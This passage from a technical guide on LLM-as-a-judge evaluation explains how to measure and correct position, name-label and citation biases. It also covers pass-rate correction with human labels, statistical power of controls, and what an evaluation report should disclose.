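Subtracting 5 points assumes that the slot affects scores equally on duplicates and on real pairs. This assumption is often wrong, and the correction can then be too large or too small.

A judge may recognise that two answers are identical and show no bias between them, yet choose by position once the answers differ. Llama-3.1-8B did this in tests by Usami and colleagues. A correction based on its verdicts on identical answers would have changed nothing, even though its results on differing answers depended almost entirely on position.

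Subtraction can also remove too much. In the forced-choice model used earlier, a first-slot share of 55% on duplicates corresponds to a slot advantage of about 0.13 standard deviations of the noise. An advantage this small rarely changes the verdict when one answer is clearly better. The table shows how often the first slot would win if the better answer came first in half of the pairs.

| Quality gap, in standard deviations of the noise | First slot wins | Excess over 50% |
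|---|---|---|
| 0 (duplicates) | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 53.0% | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 50.7% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 50.1% | 0.1 points |

If most of the real pairs had a gap of 2, subtracting 5 points would remove more than 4 points of genuine advantage. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that judges reverse less often when two answers differ more in quality.

Pairs of identical responses are useful for finding faults in a judge, but they are a poor source of correction factors for the main result. Swapping the order of the responses in the main comparison avoids this problem because it measures the effect of position on the pairs being evaluated.

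### How balanced order shrinks a real difference

Balancing the order removes the direction of a position bias. It doesn't restore the verdicts that the bias has spoiled.

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 40% of the pairs and the better answer on the rest. X's answer is better on 60% of the pairs in each group. X's expected win rate then depends on how often its answer comes first.

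| Order | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 76% |
| X always second | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
| Each first half the time | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 | 56% |

With balanced order, the judge correctly puts X ahead, but X's measured lead over an even split is 6 points instead of the true 10. If the developer judges each pair once in random order, detecting this smaller lead takes about 2.8 times as many questions as detecting the true lead would.

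The developer can recover the 60% by swapping the order of the answers. If the developer runs the judge on 400 pairs in both orders, the judge picks the same slot both times on 160 pairs and the same answer both times on 240. X wins 144 of those 240, or 60%.

This calculation assumes that X is better equally often among the 160 reversed pairs and the 240 consistent ones, which the verdicts cannot confirm. Judges tend to reverse on close pairs. If X is better on only half of the reversed pairs, it is better on 224 of the 400, or 56%, and the balanced figure is correct. Without any assumption about the reversed pairs, X's true share could be anywhere from 36% to 76%.

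Random guessing causes a further error. If the judge guesses on the 40% instead of following the slot, it will pick the same answer twice on half of those pairs by chance, so the consistent pairs will include 80 guesses. X would win 184 of the 320 consistent pairs, or 57.5%, so keeping only the consistent verdicts would recover just part of the lost difference.

Dropping the reversed pairs makes X's lead look larger but adds no evidence that X is better. With 400 pairs judged in both orders, X's share is 56% across all pairs and 60% across the consistent ones, and both figures are about 3.1 standard errors above 50%. The developer should report both figures and the number of reversals.

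### Adjusting for the author's name

Evaluators can make a similar adjustment for identity bias. Suppose that the judge saw the models' names when it gave X an average of 7.4 and Y an average of 7.1. The developer takes 100 answers from each model and scores them again with a neutral label. X's answers turn out to score 0.20 points higher with X's name than without it, and Y's answers score 0.05 lower with Y's name. The adjusted lead is

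$$0.30 - (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.05$$

The developer has to measure the effect of each name on the same answers that carry it in the main comparison, because a gap found on one set of texts may not apply to another. In Popov's studies, Gemini's own label helped texts from Gemini's model family about three times as much as it helped Popov's own prose.

Subtracting the average label effect is much less reliable for single documents. Claude scored Popov's four texts 0.10 points lower on average under its own family's label than under rival labels, but it scored the exam answer 0.75 higher. Correcting the exam answer for the average effect would add 0.10 to its score and increase the error to 0.85.

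This variation matters less when scores are averaged over many texts. For Claude, the document-specific part of the label effect had a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If this part is independent for two labels, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 0.31 points across texts. A control with four texts would then estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.16 points. With 100 texts, the standard error would be 0.03, which is small enough to assess a lead of 0.30.

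Popov suggests scrambling the metadata before judging, which is a better remedy than adjustment where it is possible. Adjustment is mainly useful when nobody can rerun the evaluation, for example because the provider has withdrawn the judge model.

### What a non-significant control leaves open

X's 56% in the main comparison was just 1 percentage point above the 55% in the duplicate control, but the 56% was statistically significant ($p = 0.02$) and the 55% was not ($p = 0.16$). A developer who only checked significance would miss how close the two shares are and conclude that the judge had no position bias and that X was better.

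The control was too small to support a claim that there was no bias. A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it has a good chance of finding, usually 80%. At the 5% significance level,

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

With 200 duplicates, the standard error is 3.5 points and the minimum detectable effect is 9.9 points. The control would reliably detect a judge that picks the first slot 60% of the time, but it would miss many judges with a bias large enough to produce X's lead.

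For scores, Popov calculated the size of his control from

$$N = \frac{k \sigma^2 (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of scores per label, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Delta$ is the effect the control has to detect, and $k$ is 2 when the test compares two labels. The two $z$ values depend on the significance level and the power. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of scores needed.

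Noise was lower in Popov's main run than in the pilot, which made some of the non-significant results informative. Gemini's average score under Chen's name was 0.010 points lower than its average under the neutral filename and Sergey's name, with an interval for the difference from −0.037 to +0.018. This rules out an average effect of 0.05 points in either direction for those four texts. It doesn't rule out effects on single texts, because the average includes differences of −0.23 for the book and +0.17 for the exam answer.

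To claim that a bias is absent, the evaluator should choose the largest acceptable bias in advance and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside that limit. For forced choices, keeping the interval within 2 points of 50% takes about 2,400 duplicates, even if the judge picks each slot exactly half the time. Balancing the order requires no extra judgments, so it makes more sense than keeping X in the first slot and trying to prove that the slot doesn't matter.

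The opposite mistake is to treat an inconclusive control, such as gpt-oss-120b's on duplicates, as proof of a bias.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

Giving a judge identical responses can show that it is biased, but doesn't measure how often it accepts a bad answer. People have to label a sample of answers to measure that.

Suppose the judge marks each answer as valid or invalid. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid answers that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid answers that it rejects. If the true share of valid answers is $\theta$, the judge will accept

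$$p = \text{TPR} \times \theta + (1 - \text{TNR})(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. Judges like these recognise good answers but accept most of the bad ones too. With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a model that the judge passes 90% of the time has a true rate of

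$$\frac{0.90 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.15}{0.21} \approx 71\%$$

Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies the sampling error by almost 5. With 400 judged answers, the standard error of the 90% is 1.5 points before correction and 7.1 after. If the TPR and TNR come from 200 labelled answers, the uncertainty in those rates raises the corrected standard error to about 12 points. If those 200 answers are a random sample from the same model, the human labels alone give a far more precise estimate, since the share that people accept has a standard error of 3.2 points.

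The formula can mislead badly when the judge is more lenient towards one model. Suppose models X and Y both give valid answers 71% of the time, but the judge rejects 25% of X's invalid answers and 35% of Y's. Overall, it passes 90% of X's answers and 87% of Y's. A developer who corrects both results with the error rates for X will turn this false lead of 3 points into one of about 14. The developer therefore needs labelled answers from both models and should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

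A simpler correction doesn't divide by anything. People label a random sample of the judged answers, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its pass rate on the full set:

$$\hat{\theta} = p_{\text{all}} - (p_{\text{sample}} - h_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people accepted. If the judge passes 90% of all answers and 91% of the sample, and people accept 72% of the sample, the corrected rate is $90 - (91 - 72) = 71\%$.

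How much this correction helps depends on the judge's accuracy. For a model with a true rate of 71%, 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 3.2 points. Adding 4,000 scores from a judge with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 85% would reduce it to about 2.1 points, the equivalent of more than doubling the number of human labels. A judge with AICET's error rates would leave it at about 3.2, so its verdicts would add almost nothing to the labels.

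AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* compares its own method, a regression that models each judge's bias, with ways of combining the verdicts of 14 judges. Majority voting reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because the judges shared a tendency to accept invalid outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges called it invalid reduced the largest error to 2.8%, and the regression reduced it to 1.2%. The regression used human labels for the outputs of five models, which took about 200 hours to annotate. That is a lot of work for one comparison, but more reasonable for a team that will use the same judges on many new models.

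The human labels can be unreliable too. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations in which Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested ways to divide a labelling budget. About 1,000 labels were often enough if they were divided well. Estimating agreement with the majority verdict requires many examples with few raters each, while capturing the range of human opinion generally requires more than ten raters per example. A developer who wants to correct a pass rate usually needs the majority verdict, so labelling more answers is better than adding raters to each one.

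The raters should not see the judge's verdicts. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which an AI's suggestions shifted crowdworkers' labels towards its own choices. A correction based on such labels would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### When removing a bias also removes real differences

When a wording control fails, many developers will instruct the judge to ignore the feature. This can suppress the bias but also damage the main result.

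Zhao and colleagues' experiments on citation marks show both effects. With the plain prompt, when two answers to a general-knowledge question had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. When the cited answer was slightly less specific, GPT-5.5 still chose it 50.5% of the time. Stricter prompts reduced that second figure to zero, and accuracy on pairs with a plainly wrong answer stayed at 93% or higher. A developer who checked only these last two results would think the stricter prompts had worked.

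Neither result shows the ties described earlier, which the stricter prompts produced when one correct answer left out a necessary step. The loss also appeared on a second set of 50 pairs, about financial calculations, where DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the complete answer 88% to 95% of the time with the three mildest prompts and 46% of the time with the prompt that puts correctness first.

A tie can therefore mean different things, depending on the pair.

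| Difference between the answers | How people judged the pairs | What a tie means |
|---|---|---|
| Only the citation marks | Equal content by construction | The judge has ignored the marks, as it should |
| One is slightly more specific | At least one annotator chose a tie on 96% | The judge is about as uncertain as people are |
| One leaves out a necessary step | At least one annotator chose a tie on 9% | The judge has missed a real difference |

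The correctness-first prompt led Claude to declare ties on 42% of the pairs with a missing step and DeepSeek on 33%. People had also chosen a tie on only 12% of the pairs Claude called ties and 15% of those DeepSeek did, so most of the ties did not reflect human uncertainty.

These lost decisions shrink the main result, as position bias did. Suppose X is truly better on 60% of pairs like these, and each tie counts as half a win. If Claude calls ties on the same share of each model's true wins and its other verdicts are correct, its 28.5% tie rate with the correctness-first prompt will give X a win rate of 57.2%, and its 89% tie rate with the strictest prompt will give X 51.1%. The developer would need about nine times as many questions to detect X's lead with the strictest prompt as with a judge that never tied.

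Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost decisions by splitting the task into two calls. The first call turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, supporting steps and any gaps, leaving out the citation display. The second compares the records. All three commercial judges then chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time and never chose the incomplete answer with citations. The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, and the first call may introduce errors. Because the first call also notes missing steps, it does part of the judging before the comparison. Even so, the recovery is good evidence that a judge can ignore citations while still assessing the content.

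### Weighing different kinds of error

Whether a stricter prompt is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. Usami and colleagues give a formula for the expected loss per comparison. For duplicates, they multiply the rates of false preferences and invalid replies by the loss each causes. For pairs with a better answer, they do the same for wrong choices, ties and invalid replies. They then average the two results, weighted by how often each type of pair will occur in use.

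Suppose 1% of the comparisons will be duplicates. A wrong choice, a false preference and an invalid reply each add 1 to the loss, and a tie on a pair where one answer is better adds 0.25. Qwen2.5-32B had no false preferences on duplicates, so only the 204 comparisons where one answer is better contribute to its loss.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices | 35 | 16 |
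| Ties | 1 | 67 |
| Invalid replies | 0 | 1 |
| Total cost | 35.25 | 33.75 |
| Expected loss, with 1% duplicates | 0.171 | 0.164 |

The strict prompt is slightly better with these penalties, even though it failed the positive control. It stops being better once the penalty for a tie exceeds about 27% of the penalty for a wrong choice. If the penalty for an invalid reply were 5 instead of 1, the single invalid reply would make the neutral prompt better. With totals this close, the developer shouldn't put much weight on the ranking.

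A judge can have a lower expected loss with a prompt under which it fails the duplicate control than with one under which it passes. With the original loss weights, gpt-oss-120b has an expected loss of 0.063 with the neutral prompt, under which it missed certification, and 0.076 with the strict prompt, under which it passed. The neutral prompt produced fewer wrong choices and fewer ties, and two false preferences between duplicates add very little to the loss when only 1% of the comparisons are duplicates.

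The formula leaves out pairs of answers that differ in wording but are equally good, which is a serious omission because biases are often strongest on such pairs. Usami and colleagues also have not tested whether choosing a judge by this formula reduces losses in practice.

### What to report

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends that teams score the same output several times to measure stability, compare the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected metric, and use more than one judge. Teams can also give each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

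The advice about chance is well founded. Suppose 90% of the outputs in a test set are valid and the judge has AICET's error rates of 96% and 25%. It will agree with people on 88.9% of the outputs, which sounds good. But chance alone would produce 85.1% agreement between raters who accept outputs as often as these two do. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.889 - 0.851}{1 - 0.851} \approx 0.25$$

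*Reliability without Validity* likewise criticises the usual reliance on uncorrected agreement. But kappa can be very low when nearly all outputs belong in one category, even if the raters almost always agree, so Zhao and colleagues used other statistics. Reporting the true positive and true negative rates separately avoids this problem and gives readers the numbers they need to correct a pass rate.

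As Lagonsin describes it, Google's guidance names position and verbosity bias as risks, but none of its three parts is a control with identical or matched responses. A judge that always favours the first slot would pass the stability check. A second judge would reveal that bias only if it didn't have the same bias, and judges can share tendencies: all five of the 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding. A fuller report would therefore add several items to Google's list.

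| What to disclose | In the three parts of Google's guidance? |
|---|---|
| Variation when the same request is repeated | Yes |
| Agreement with people, corrected for chance | Yes |
| Results from at least two judge models | Yes |
| Judge model, prompt, settings, parser and dates of the run | Not mentioned |
| Ties, wins for each slot and invalid replies on duplicates | No |
| Reversals when the answers swap places | No |
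| Label and wording controls, with intervals and minimum detectable effects | No |
| Ties and errors on pairs with a known better answer, before and after any prompt change | No |
| The main result before and after adjustment, with the assumptions | No |

The report should also give the number of people who labelled the human sample and how often they agreed. The Hindustan Times article cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half of those papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed with one another.

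An adequate disclosure for the comparison in which X always came first could be short: "X won 56% of 400 forced choices, and its response was always shown first. The judge also chose the first response in 55% of 200 pairs of identical responses (95% interval 48% to 62%). If the position effect is equally strong on real pairs, X's remaining advantage is 1 percentage point (95% interval −7 to +9). We draw no conclusion about which model is better."
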